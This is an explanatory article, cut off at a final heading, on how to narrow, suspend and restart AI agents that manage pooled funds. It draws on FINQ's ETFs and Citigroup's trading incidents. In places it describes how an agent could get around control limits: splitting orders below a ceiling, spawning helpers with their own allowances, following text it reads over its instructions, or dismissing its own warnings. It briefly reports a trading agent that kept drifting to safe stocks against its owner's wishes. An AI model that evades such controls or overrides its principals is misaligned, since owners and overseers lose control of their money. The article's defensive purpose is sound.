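# Suspending an AI system's authority over pooled money: triggers, remedies and recalibration

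## What it means to suspend an AI system that manages pooled money

Pooled assets are money from many owners, managed as one portfolio. Familiar examples are investment funds, pension schemes and company treasuries. A newer one is the on-chain treasury, a shared fund that a blockchain program holds and pays out under coded rules. In all of these, people can now let an AI system make some financial decisions without asking anyone first. The system's mandate is the set of written and technical limits on those decisions. Suspending the system means temporarily removing some or all of its power to decide alone. It may still read the news and propose trades, but a person must approve them. Alternatively, a person or a simpler rule may take over.

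An AI system is usually suspended for a deviation, which means that it has acted outside its mandate or has followed the mandate's wording while working against its purpose. Losing money is not in itself a deviation. A sound system loses money on nearly half of all days, as the figures at the end of this section show, so deviations are hard to spot from results alone.

### Who owns, governs, manages and holds the money

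Every pool has owners, who bear the gains and losses. Someone governs on their behalf, which includes hiring and dismissing the manager. The manager chooses what to buy and sell, and a custodian holds the assets and releases them on valid instructions. The typical arrangement varies with the kind of pool:

| Pool | Owners | Governs | Manages | Holds the assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fund | Shareholders | Board of trustees or directors | Investment adviser, often with a sub-adviser | Custodian bank |
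| Pension scheme | Members, to whom the scheme owes benefits | Trustees | Staff or outside managers | Custodian bank |
| Company treasury | The company and, through it, its shareholders | Board of directors | Treasurer | Banks and brokers |
| On-chain treasury | Usually the holders of a token | A token-holder vote, or a committee of key holders | Whoever has the keys, person or program | A smart contract (a program on the blockchain) |

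An AI system normally takes the manager's place, but people may still oversee it and carry out its choices. For example, the Israeli asset manager FINQ launched two exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange) in the United States in February 2026. According to FINQ's *Supplement to the Summary Prospectuses* (2026) and the prospectus filed with it, a board of trustees governs the funds, Tidal Investments is the adviser, and FINQ AI is the sub-adviser that maintains the stock-picking model. Outside firms provide services such as custody. Named portfolio managers at FINQ are responsible for day-to-day management, and one at Tidal oversees trading and execution. A person could therefore physically stop the model's choices from reaching the market in at least two places: at FINQ, where the model produces its rankings, and at Tidal, where the rankings become orders.

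If an AI system itself holds the keys to an on-chain treasury, it both manages the money and has custody of it, so no separate custodian can refuse its orders.

### What the system may do, and what kind of system it is

People in finance use "autonomous" loosely, so it helps to ask what a human still decides. At the low end of autonomy, the system only advises. The Intelligent Livermore ETF worked roughly this way at its launch. Fortune (2024) reported that people gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini financial data and investment philosophies, and the models put together a portfolio with some human help.

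One step up, the system chooses how to carry out a person's decision, such as a decision to sell a million shares today. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body for wholesale markets, gives the example of a router that splits a large order and picks a trading venue for each part. Each choice is simple, but the router makes a great many of them quickly.

At the high end, the system alone decides what to hold, how much and when, and its orders go out without approval. Suspension is serious mostly at this end, because somebody has to take responsibility for a whole portfolio the same day. People who distrust a system that only advises can stop reading its output, and a trading desk can replace one order router with another.

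FMSB argues that risk comes more from the scope and complexity of a system's task than from the technique the system uses. That seems right for how much a system can lose, but the technique determines what people have to stop when they suspend the system and what they can restore later.

A fixed statistical model is the easy case, because the rule that turns data into holdings stays the same until a person changes it. BAILA, the model behind an ETF that Ai Funds (2026) launched in August, is close to fixed. It applies Bayesian probability (updating estimates as data arrive) and portfolio optimisation to more than 30 years of market history, picks 40 to 60 stocks, and reviews them weekly. How fixed it is depends on how often its parameters change, and the company advertises it as adaptive.

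A trading policy that keeps learning changes its own parameters as results come in. FINQ's model is an example. The company says it uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and genetic algorithms (a search technique modelled on natural selection), among other methods, and that these let the system correct itself over time. The version that trades in September may therefore differ from the one people examined in February, and they can restore an earlier version only if somebody saved it.

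A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan its own steps and call tools, such as a web search, a database or a broker's order interface. Its behaviour depends on its written instructions, the version of the model it runs and any text it reads while working. It may also have more than one route to the market. *AI in Capital Markets*, by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists harm from self-learning trading algorithms and the wider risks of agentic AI as separate entries.

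### Why pooling matters

When an individual lets an agent trade their own money rather than pooled money, the owner and supervisor are the same person, who can disconnect the agent if they dislike what it does. Several brokerages, including Robinhood and Webull, now let customers connect agents such as Claude or Codex that buy and sell on their own, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. Robinhood keeps the agent's portfolio in a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade.

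An owner in a pool can't do this. Someone who sells a share of an ETF passes it to another investor, and the model keeps trading as before. Only certain large broker-dealers, known as authorised participants, can return blocks of shares to the fund. Members of a pension scheme may have no practical way to leave.

When investors leave, those who stay can also face costs. FINQ's second fund is "dollar-neutral", meaning it buys some shares and sells short an equal dollar amount of others, which it borrows and sells in the expectation that their price will fall. The fund may be unable to hand short positions to a departing investor, so it may have to unwind holdings to raise cash. FINQ warns that this can lead to brokerage costs and taxable gains that a transfer of securities would have avoided, and that the fund may then pay larger taxable distributions to its shareholders.

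This gives an owner who doubts the system a reason to leave before the others do, and the costs grow if many owners rush to leave. The pool therefore needs one party with the power to suspend the system for everyone, including the owners who want it to keep running.

### How far autonomy has gone in 2026

On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation on how firms should govern AI. The FSB found "little evidence at present" that anyone uses generative AI for fully autonomous trading, but it did find institutions exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare execution instructions in sequence.

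The FSB cites one source for this finding, the February FMSB review, which drew its observations from discussions with FMSB's own members. Those practitioners reported AI mostly as a component of larger trading systems, with price limits, order-size limits and human supervisors outside the AI layer. Their reports are good evidence about established wholesale firms, weaker evidence about start-ups, and no evidence about retail customers.

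The term "fully autonomous" is also ambiguous. Euromoney's *Foreign exchange* credited the Dutch bank ING with "fully autonomous trading algos". FMSB would not call an algorithm fully autonomous while a trader supervises it and can step in, however rarely that happens, so the two could describe the same desk differently.

Retail agents have certainly arrived, though their scale is uncertain. An executive at the brokerage Moomoo told the Journal that agents could execute some 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year, which is a forecast from a company that sells the feature. Many of the individual cases are small or simulated. One engineer profiled in Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* gave his agent $100,000 of pretend money, and found that it kept drifting towards safe blue-chip stocks when he wanted risk. He had to override it repeatedly.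 (A deviation can be too cautious as well as too bold.)

Among hedge funds, Abundance comes closest to giving AI full control. Its agents research ideas, size positions and execute trades, and some of its strategies run on AI alone, according to News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots*. But when that story appeared, Abundance's ten-person team still mostly traded the firm's own capital. At Poesis, another start-up, agents choose stocks and timing, while people set the limits and approve the trades. The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Poesis also let teams of agents run two strategies without human involvement for a week, and that both stayed within their mandates. A week provides very little evidence about rare failures. Lumenai Investments' *Lumenai to Launch First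 Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026) announced a fund with agents as decision-makers, but the fund was still only planned and had no operating history.

None of these is a regulated fund that is open to the public and verifiably run by a language-model agent alone. The nearest case with proper documents is FINQ's pair of ETFs. The prospectus describes a model that ranks the stocks in the S&P 500 daily and operates "fully autonomously, without human intervention or interference". The long-only fund typically holds the 14 to 20 top-ranked stocks. The model as described is an adaptive ranking system that takes in processed text as one of its inputs, not a language-model agent that uses tools. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, so the filing shows what FINQ has promised investors but doesn't guarantee that the model works as described.

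FINQ promises not to override the model's selections except to keep the fund within regulatory requirements, although it does monitor for malfunctions. The funds will also not take temporary defensive positions in bad markets. Under that wording, a supervisor who thinks the model is working properly but making poor selections has no obvious grounds to intervene.

The sums are tiny so far. The long-only fund held $2.37 million at the end of March, according to FINQ's shareholder report (2026), and $5.83 million on 1 September, according to Pensions & Investments' fact sheet *AIUP* (2026). In October, CNA's *AI-powered stock funds bet bots can pick stocks faster and better* counted fewer than six ETFs that rely solely on AI, with about $30 million between them. That is less than two dollars in every million of the nearly $17 trillion the ETF industry manages. A single "AI-enhanced" fund from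 Pictet, in which AI supports the investment process, had attracted $163 million.

### What suspension is not

In everyday fund language, "suspension" often means that a fund has stopped paying out withdrawals. This restricts the owners but allows the AI system to keep trading. A board can also suspend the system while leaving every owner free to withdraw. The two measures may occur together, since suspending the system may prompt many owners to ask for their money, but they are separate decisions with separate justifications.

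An exchange can halt trading in a fund's shares, or in the whole market after extreme price moves, for reasons unrelated to any one AI system's conduct. A halt in the fund's own shares places no new limits on the model that manages the fund's money.

Termination, unlike suspension, is permanent. The governing body may end the system's role and keep the pool, or end the pool itself. The QRAFT AI-Enhanced US Large Cap ETF was ended as a fund. Ultumus, a data vendor, reported in its newsletter that the fund stopped issuing new blocks of shares, ceased trading and prepared to distribute its assets to the remaining holders in proportion to their stakes. After a suspension, the pool still exists, its positions still gain and lose value, and the system may get its authority back.

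### An invented fund for the worked numbers

The hypothetical fund described here holds $500 million in listed securities, about 17 times the combined holdings of the AI-only ETFs that CNA counted. A board governs the fund, an investment firm manages it, and a custodian bank holds its assets. The firm lets a language-model agent trade within a mandate.

The fund expects to earn 5% a year more than cash would, or $25 million. Its volatility, the standard deviation of its returns (a measure of how widely they scatter around their average), is 10% a year, or $50 million. The Sharpe ratio divides yearly return above cash by yearly volatility:

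5% ÷ 10% = 0.5

If returns are normally distributed, a fund with this ratio does worse than cash in about 31% of years even though nothing is wrong with it.

To get from a year to a day, assume that each day's return is independent of the last. Variances then add up across days, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. With 252 trading days in a year:

$50 million ÷ √252 ≈ $50 million ÷ 15.87 ≈ $3.15 million

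The average daily gain above cash is only $25 million ÷ 252, or about $0.1 million. A single day's result is therefore almost all noise, and the fund falls short of cash on about 49 days in 100.

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. For a one-day 99% VaR that share is 1%. On a normal distribution 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.326 standard deviations below the average, so, leaving out the small average gain:

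2.326 × $3.15 million ≈ $7.3 million

That is about 1.5% of the fund, and the agent should lose more than this on two or three days a year while working as intended. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve implies, so the true number of days is probably higher. VaR also doesn't measure how large the losses that exceed it will be.

Drawdown is the fall in the portfolio's value from its previous peak, however long the fall takes. If the fund climbs to $520 million and then drops to $494 million, the drawdown is $26 million, or 5%. The engineer's simulated agent in the Los Angeles Times story gained about 7% in 30 days, ahead of the S&P 500, but had drawdowns of up to 22% along the way. An account that falls 22% needs a gain of about 28% to get back to its peak.

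Withdrawals can also cost the owners who stay. Suppose the owners of a tenth of a $500 million fund withdraw their $50 million, and selling securities to pay them costs 1%, or $500,000. If the fund pays them at the value from before the sales, the remaining owners bear the whole $500,000, which is 0.11% of their $450 million.

The agent makes about 40 decisions a day, or some 10,000 a year. If a suspension required one person to approve each decision, and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 400 minutes a day, which is longer than the 390-minute trading session.

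## Writing a mandate that can be narrowed or withdrawn

One person can't review all 40 of the invented fund's daily decisions in a trading session, so the fund's mandate has to say which decisions the agent may make alone. If the mandate treats borrowing as a separate permission, a board that later worries about the agent's use of borrowed money can withdraw that permission and leave the agent trading with the fund's own cash. The simplest wording, a single grant such as "the agent may manage the portfolio", would let the board only withdraw everything or leave everything in place.

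### Splitting authority into permissions

Seven permissions cover most of what a trading agent can do: which instruments it may trade, how large an order may be, how much total exposure it may have, whether it may borrow, which counterparties (brokers and other trading partners) it may deal with, whether it may transfer money out of the pool, and whether it may delegate work to other agents. The mandate should list what the agent may do and forbid the rest. If the mandate only bans options and futures, the agent can still buy a leveraged ETF, which has much the same effect because it uses derivatives to multiply an index's daily return.

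Permissions to trade should also separate opening a position from reducing one. If the board withdraws permission to sell short, the agent still has to buy shares back to close its existing short positions. If the software blocks all trading in them, the fund keeps the positions that worried the board. Some permissions also depend on others. A dollar-neutral fund like FINQ's can't stay balanced without short selling, so removing that permission ends the strategy.

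A strict limit on one permission doesn't make up for a missing limit on another. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a vendor's comment on the FSB's draft practices, argues that good controls elsewhere can't offset certain gaps, such as unrestricted access to customers' money. That seems right, because an agent with a $5 million order limit and an unlimited payment permission could still empty the account in one transfer.

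### Where to enforce each limit

A firm can put a limit in the agent's instructions or in its own software. It can also rely on an outside control, such as a broker, custodian or smart contract, that must accept an order or payment before it goes through.

Instructions are the weakest place to set limits, because the agent interprets them, and text it reads while working may lead it to ignore them. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, make the same point about policy documents, since nothing between an agent's decision and its execution enforces them. Instructions still help steer the agent away from orders the software would reject. They also record the mandate's purpose, which people need when they judge whether the agent has worked against it.

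| Permission | In the instructions | In the firm's software | At the broker, custodian or smart contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | The agent must recognise what it may buy | Rejects anything not on an approved list | The broker leaves options and futures disabled; the contract accepts only named tokens |
| Order size | The agent must work out the value correctly | Calculates the value from separate price data | The broker or exchange rejects large single orders |
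| Total exposure | The agent must keep count across all its orders | Adds up all positions and pending orders | Each broker knows only about its own account |
| Borrowing | The agent must notice when a trade needs credit | Compares exposure with the pool's own money | The broker offers a cash account with no lending |
| Counterparties | The agent must check each name | Sends orders only to approved firms | The custodian settles only with named brokers; the contract deals only with named addresses |
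| Transfers out | The agent must resist a convincing request | Gives the agent no payment function | The custodian pays only registered accounts, after two people sign; the contract requires several keys |
| Delegation | The agent must not recruit others | Issues no new credentials and counts helpers' orders towards the same totals | Outsiders can't tell agents apart unless each has its own credentials |

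The best place to enforce a limit depends on the permission. A custodian is well placed to stop transfers out, because it holds the money. The firm's own software usually has to limit total exposure, because orders to all the brokers come together there. If an AI system holds the keys to an on-chain treasury, a smart contract may be the only place outside the system to enforce a limit. Even that fails if the system's key also lets it rewrite the contract.

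Outside parties set limits to protect themselves, and those limits may not suit the pool. Aldridge and Krawciw draw on press reports to describe Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by people rather than an AI system. Its holdings of publicly traded shares reached up to four times the capital behind them. At that level, a 25% fall in the shares wipes out the capital, and in July 2026 many AI-related shares fell 30% or more in two weeks. The fund's lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell its entire public share portfolio at a discount. Its assets fell from about $45 billion to about $10 billion. A tighter borrowing limit in the fund's own systems could have forced it to sell earlier, probably at better prices.

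A firm's own software can also fail without anyone there noticing. In May 2021, Citigroup's London broker-dealer generated more than a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large UK banks and investment firms, explained the cause in its penalty decision, the *Final Notice* (2024). Technicians had switched off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug had switched off the control on repeated orders. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup's risk staff did. This is a good reason to enforce the most important limits in two places run by different organisations.

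### A ceiling on each action and a ceiling on the total

For order size, Aldridge and Krawciw propose a rule that they call bounded action authority. The agent may carry out an action *a* alone only if

v(a) ≤ κ

where v(a) is the action's value and κ is a ceiling for that agent. If the value is higher, a person has to approve the action. Because an agent could take many small actions that add up to a large one, the authors add a second ceiling, K, on the total over a rolling period:

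sum of v(a) over the period ≤ K

An agent that breaches this ceiling loses its power to act alone until people have reviewed it. Both ceilings apply regardless of the model's confidence in its decision, unlike the paper's confidence-based trigger. The paper recommends that people outside the agent's development team help set the ceilings, and that they be lower for agents that act without supervision or whose actions are hard to undo.

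This proposal is for customer-facing agents that grant refunds or change credit limits, so applying it to a fund goes beyond its intended use. The paper uses synthetic data to test its monitors for drifting behaviour and to simulate crowded trades, but it doesn't test the ceilings.

Suppose the invented fund sets κ at $5 million, or 1% of its assets, and K at $25 million a day, or 5%. The agent then places ten orders of $4.9 million each. Every order is below the first ceiling, so with that ceiling alone the agent could trade $49 million without asking anyone. The second ceiling stops it halfway:

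5 × $4.9 million = $24.5 million, which is within the limit

6 × $4.9 million = $29.4 million, which is not

The mandate should define a "day" as a rolling 24 hours. If the count restarted each morning, the agent could trade $24.5 million just before the close and another $24.5 million just after the next opening.

A firm also has to decide what "value" means. An option that costs $100,000 can give exposure to $5 million of shares, so the cash price is a poor measure. If sales count towards the total, the agent may run out of allowance while trying to leave a falling market, but if they don't, a mistaken sale of half the portfolio goes unchecked. A separate, higher ceiling for selling shares the fund already owns is a reasonable compromise, provided the software checks the holding rather than relying on the agent's description of the trade.

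Delegation can make the second ceiling ineffective. If the agent starts ten helpers and each gets its own $25 million, the daily total becomes $250 million. The helpers should therefore draw on the same allowance. Aldridge and Krawciw also recommend watching the combined total when several agents share an underlying model, because an update to that model could cause them all to make the same mistake.

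Some harmful behaviour stays below both ceilings. If sales and purchases count equally, the agent can sell $12.5 million of shares and buy $12.5 million of others every day, which replaces half the fund's portfolio in 20 trading days. If all the purchases are in one industry, only a limit on total exposure to that industry will stop the agent.

An agent can also cause a loss by telling someone else to act. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought full-price tickets, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for about C$812. A ceiling on the chatbot's actions would not have applied, because it had only made a statement. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest that an action's value should include what people will foreseeably do because of the agent's words. In a fund, an agent's message asking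 the treasurer to move $8 million would count as an $8 million action.

### How much work approvals create

If the agent makes 40 decisions a day and one in 20 exceeds its $5 million ceiling, the fund needs two reviews a day. At ten minutes each, they take 20 minutes of one person's time. If the board cut the ceiling to $1 million and ten decisions a day exceeded it, the reviews would take 100 minutes. These frequencies are invented, but a real firm could calculate its own by applying the proposed ceiling to its past orders.

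A breach of the daily ceiling is harder to staff because every remaining decision that day then needs approval, which is again slightly more than one person can handle. The firm must either have a second reviewer on call or accept that some trades won't happen that day.

A review is only useful if the reviewer thinks about the order. Certavixx warns that human oversight can exist formally after it has "degraded into routine approval". It offers no data, but a simple example makes the worry plausible. Two approvals a day come to about 500 a year. If two of those orders contain a serious mistake, the reviewer sees roughly 250 sound orders for every bad one and has good reason to expect the next to be sound. A reviewer who properly checks one order in five will on average miss 1.6 of the two mistakes, but the firm's records will show that a human approved every order.

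Lowering the ceiling doesn't necessarily help. At $1 million, the reviewer handles about 2,500 orders a year, which makes the two worst mistakes harder to find. The firm can check whether reviewers are approving orders out of habit by measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse. A more direct test is to insert a few deliberately faulty orders, which the software will discard even if the reviewer approves them.

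### Warnings, blocks and Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Trading firms distinguish between soft blocks, which are warnings a trader can override, and hard blocks, which an individual trader can't. Citigroup's London broker-dealer used both, and the events of 2 May 2022 show the difference.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, according to *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK markets. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

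The trader checked the size, but in a field that depended on a missing data feed. Without the feed, the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the rest were soft warnings. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once without reading the full list. A final screen gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

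| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by that system after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes later, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. It lost $48 million. The damage could easily have been worse with a different algorithm, because the one chosen spread its sales over the whole day.

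The hard blocks stopped any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million, so each passed individually, like the invented fund's orders of $4.9 million. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the basket's total. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have prevented the incident. This is the best available evidence for a second ceiling. It is only one case, but the FCA's conclusion follows almost directly from the figures, because the orders that got through totalled $196 billion, far above the $4 billion limit.

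London had a soft block on the total, set at $100 million. It was triggered, but it couldn't show the basket's value because of the missing data, and the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to find the alert. An absolute block should reject any order whose value it can't calculate.

Alerts to other staff didn't help either. The trading system raised 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and the desk covering for absent colleagues escalated none of them. Another monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

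The habit of dismissing warnings probably contributed. In an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up containing a relevant warning. According to the PRA, the trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year found that managers in a related share-trading business weren't monitoring overrides. This evidence concerns people dismissing warnings about their own orders, so reviewers of an AI agent's orders may behave differently, although they too would see mostly harmless cases. A warning doesn't limit the agent if the agent can dismiss it by itself.

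The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's penalty covered four years of weak controls as well as the mistaken basket. The PRA's action was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the PRA.

Hard blocks can also cause losses. In May 2018, Citigroup tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit on single orders. Staff split the purchase in two and got the first part in before the auction closed, but noticed the rejected sale too late. The one-sided purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. Software should accept or reject linked orders as a group.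 The incident also shows that traders can get around a limit on single orders by splitting them.

The invented fund could block any order above $15 million and any order that takes the day's total above $50 million, even if a person has approved it. Both limits would sit above the fund's two approval ceilings. Suppose the agent wants to buy $2 million of a $250 share but enters 2,000,000 as the quantity instead of 8,000. That order is worth $500 million, the value of the entire fund. With only the approval ceilings, it would go to a reviewer, who might approve it out of habit. The $15 million block rejects it whatever the reviewer decides. If the agent spreads the same mistake over 100 orders of $5 million, the $50 million block stops all but ten of them, or all of them if the software checks the orders together.

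A block is reliable only if changes to it are controlled. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders at Citigroup made about 985 changes to a maximum-size limit in another system, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's policy required and that they didn't know they needed. In March 2020, because the pandemic had made markets volatile, staff also loosened a control that suspends trading in a share after a sharp price move, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the mistaken basket, more than two years later. The fund's software should therefore reject any increase in a block unless someone outside the trading team has approved it, and a temporary increase should expire on a set date.

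## Who may suspend the system, and what the rules require

Some organisations can stop some or all of the invented fund's trading without its permission. A broker can refuse the fund's orders, and the company that supplies the language model can cut off access. The fund therefore has to prepare for stops it didn't choose, as well as decide whom it authorises to suspend the agent.

### Who can stop the trading

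The table shows what is typical for a fund like this one. Contracts can change many of the entries, and the last column is a judgement about incentives.

| Party | How fast it can act | What it can see | What may bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the manager's trading staff) | Seconds, if someone is watching | The agent's orders, instructions and logs | Their pay and reputation depend on the agent's results |
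| Independent risk officer | Minutes, with a control of their own | Positions, limits and alerts | They get blamed for losses and get little credit for gains |
| Board or trustees | Hours or days, unless one member can act alone | Periodic reports, mostly from the manager | They rely on the manager's account of events |
| Broker | Milliseconds for automatic blocks | Only the orders that it handles | It earns commission and protects its own capital |
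| Custodian | When a trade settles or a payment is due | Cash, holdings and payment instructions | It fears liability for refusing a valid instruction |
| Trading venue | Milliseconds for automatic blocks | All orders on its own market | It earns fees and cares about the market more than the fund |
| Model supplier | At once, by cutting off access | Requests and answers, but rarely the portfolio | It has its own legal and commercial worries |
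| Regulator | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | Data from many firms, often after the event | It may hesitate if a firm could challenge it in court |

The covering desk escalated none of its alerts about Citigroup's mistaken basket, which suggests that these speeds matter little if nobody is paying attention. The regulators had the strongest legal powers of anyone involved, but they issued their fines two years later.

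A custodian is a poor choice for stopping trades. US shares settle one business day after the trade, so the fund has already committed to a purchase by the time the custodian pays for it. Refusing to pay would put the fund in default without undoing the trade. A custodian is much more useful for blocking transfers out of the pool.

A model supplier can stop the agent for reasons unrelated to the fund. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. If the invented fund had moved its agent to Fable 5 in the week of the order, it would have lost the agent for about 11 trading days and missed about 440 decisions.

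Giving many people the power to stop something doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Paid staff are different from strangers in a station, but the alerts that Citigroup's staff didn't escalate suggest that they can fail in a similar way. The fund's mandate should therefore give one named person in each trading session a duty to stop the agent when something looks wrong, though others can still have the power to stop it.

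The risk officer is probably the best person to suspend the agent. An officer who fears blame for losses will sometimes stop it unnecessarily, but that is less harmful than a trader leaving it running because they are reluctant to admit that it has gone wrong. The officer needs a control that works without the trading team's help, and pay that doesn't depend on the agent's profits.

A second AI system could also monitor the first. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, a practice known as "AI as a judge". Such a monitor could check every order at any hour. If it runs on the same underlying model as the agent, however, it may fail to flag the agent's mistakes because it is prone to the same ones. The fund could let the monitor stop new purchases but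 give it no role in restarting them.

### One person to stop, several to restart

Many safety arrangements let one person stop a process but require several to restart it. The main argument for doing the same with the fund is that a mistaken stop would cost less than a late one.

Suppose that three people watch the agent, and each has a 70% chance of recognising a serious deviation in time. If any one of them can stop the agent, the chance that someone does is:

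1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

If two people must agree, the chance falls to 78.4%. But the one-person rule causes more mistaken stops. If each person wrongly wants to stop the agent in 1% of months, the fund will have a mistaken stop about once every three years under the one-person rule and almost never under the two-person rule.

A mistaken stop is usually cheap. The fund expects to earn about $0.1 million a day above cash, and a one-day suspension would cost it less than that because it would still hold its shares. Waiting for a second person could cost far more. The agent makes a decision about every ten minutes and can place orders of up to $5 million each, so if the second person takes half an hour to find, it can place three more orders worth up to $15 million in total.

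These figures depend on the three people judging independently. If they all look at the same dashboard and it freezes, having three people is no better than having one.

The argument is weaker when stopping the agent is dangerous. Stopping it halfway through buying one share and selling another may leave the fund with only half of the trade, which is how Citigroup lost $2.7 million in 2018. One person should therefore be able to block new positions, but selling the portfolio should need more approval. This separation also limits sabotage, since an employee who stops the agent out of malice can't use the same power to sell the fund's holdings or move its cash.

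Once restarted, the agent can lose money again, and there is normally time to discuss the decision first. The trading team will often be keen to restart, and the person who stopped the agent may be under pressure to admit a mistake, so a second and third opinion are useful. Citigroup's loosened price control, which went unreviewed for so long, shows what can happen when it is too easy to give a system more freedom.

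But a restart rule can be too strict. Suppose the fund names three approvers, and each can be reached on 80% of days. All three can be reached on only 51% of days, while at least two can be reached on 90%. If any one of them can veto a restart, a disagreement could leave the agent suspended indefinitely, even though nobody decided to remove it. Requiring approval from only two of the three, and setting a date by which the board must settle any disagreement, avoids most of these delays.

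Staff may also hesitate to stop the agent if they know restarting it will take a week of meetings. The fund can reduce that worry by letting any two approvers reverse an obvious mistake, such as a stop on the wrong account, within the hour.

### What trustees and fund boards can order

Many governing bodies already have a legal duty to supervise whoever manages the money. In England and Wales, section 22 of the Trustee Act 2000 applies when trustees appoint a person or firm to act for them, which the Act calls an agent. The trustees must keep the arrangement under review. If circumstances make it appropriate, they must consider whether they need to use any "power of intervention" they have, such as giving the agent directions or revoking its appointment. If they decide that they need to use such a power, they must do so.

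If the agent manages investments, trustees must also assess whether it complies with their written policy statement and revise the statement when necessary. For an AI-run pool, that statement is a natural place to put the mandate's purpose.

Section 22 requires trustees to consider using the powers "that they have", so the agreement with the manager still needs to spell out what directions they can give and how quickly the manager must obey. The section doesn't govern how most pension schemes appoint investment managers, because the Act bars occupational pension trustees from using its agency powers for investment, and they delegate under the Pensions Act 1995 instead. The Act also excludes trustees of authorised unit trusts, a common kind of retail fund. Section 22 therefore matters most for private trusts and many charities.

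In the United States, section 15(a) of the Investment Company Act of 1940 requires a registered fund to have a written contract with its investment adviser. The contract must allow the fund's board, or its shareholders by majority vote, to end it at any time without penalty, on no more than 60 days' written notice. The section also covers sub-advisers, so it applies to both Tidal Investments and the firm behind FINQ's stock-picking model.

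The contract may require no more than 60 days' notice, and a well-drafted one can require less. If the invented fund's contract required the full 60 days, the agent could make more than 1,600 decisions before the contract ended. Shareholders normally have to approve a replacement for a dismissed adviser, but SEC rules let the board appoint a temporary one for up to 150 days while it arranges the vote.

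Both laws apply to the human or corporate manager, not the software. A program can't be an agent under the Trustee Act or an adviser under the Investment Company Act, because both roles require a legal person. Trustees can direct a manager to stop using a program, but they can't give the program itself a legally effective order. If the manager refuses or doesn't respond, the trustees' remaining statutory options are slow and drastic.

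Contracts have to fill this gap. The agreement between the invented fund and its manager should contain at least these terms:

- The board, or one member acting for it, can order the manager to suspend the agent in whole or in part without ending the contract. The order takes effect when a named person receives it.
- The manager must keep someone available who can run the portfolio without the agent.
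- If the manager doesn't act within, say, 15 minutes, the broker must disable the agent's credentials on the board's instruction. The broker has to sign up to this as well, since a contract between the board and the manager doesn't bind it.
- The manager must tell the board about every stop, including those by outsiders, and keep the records from before and after it.

The fund also needs terms with the model supplier. The FSB's June draft recommends that contracts with AI suppliers give financial institutions rights to information and audits, and cover business continuity and termination. For this fund, notice of model updates matters almost as much as notice that the supplier is withdrawing the model, because an updated model may behave differently under the same instructions.

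A promise like FINQ's not to override its model complicates any such contract. The board can still end FINQ's appointment, but if it suspends the model because it distrusts the model's choices, it might be departing from the strategy described to investors in the prospectus. A fund that wants a broad power to suspend should describe that power in its prospectus from the start.

A company's directors can quickly suspend an AI agent by ordering the treasurer to disconnect it. The token holders of an on-chain treasury can't act that quickly if every decision needs a vote lasting several days, so the treasury needs a smaller group that can pause payments before the vote.

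### Binding rules stop orders more often than systems

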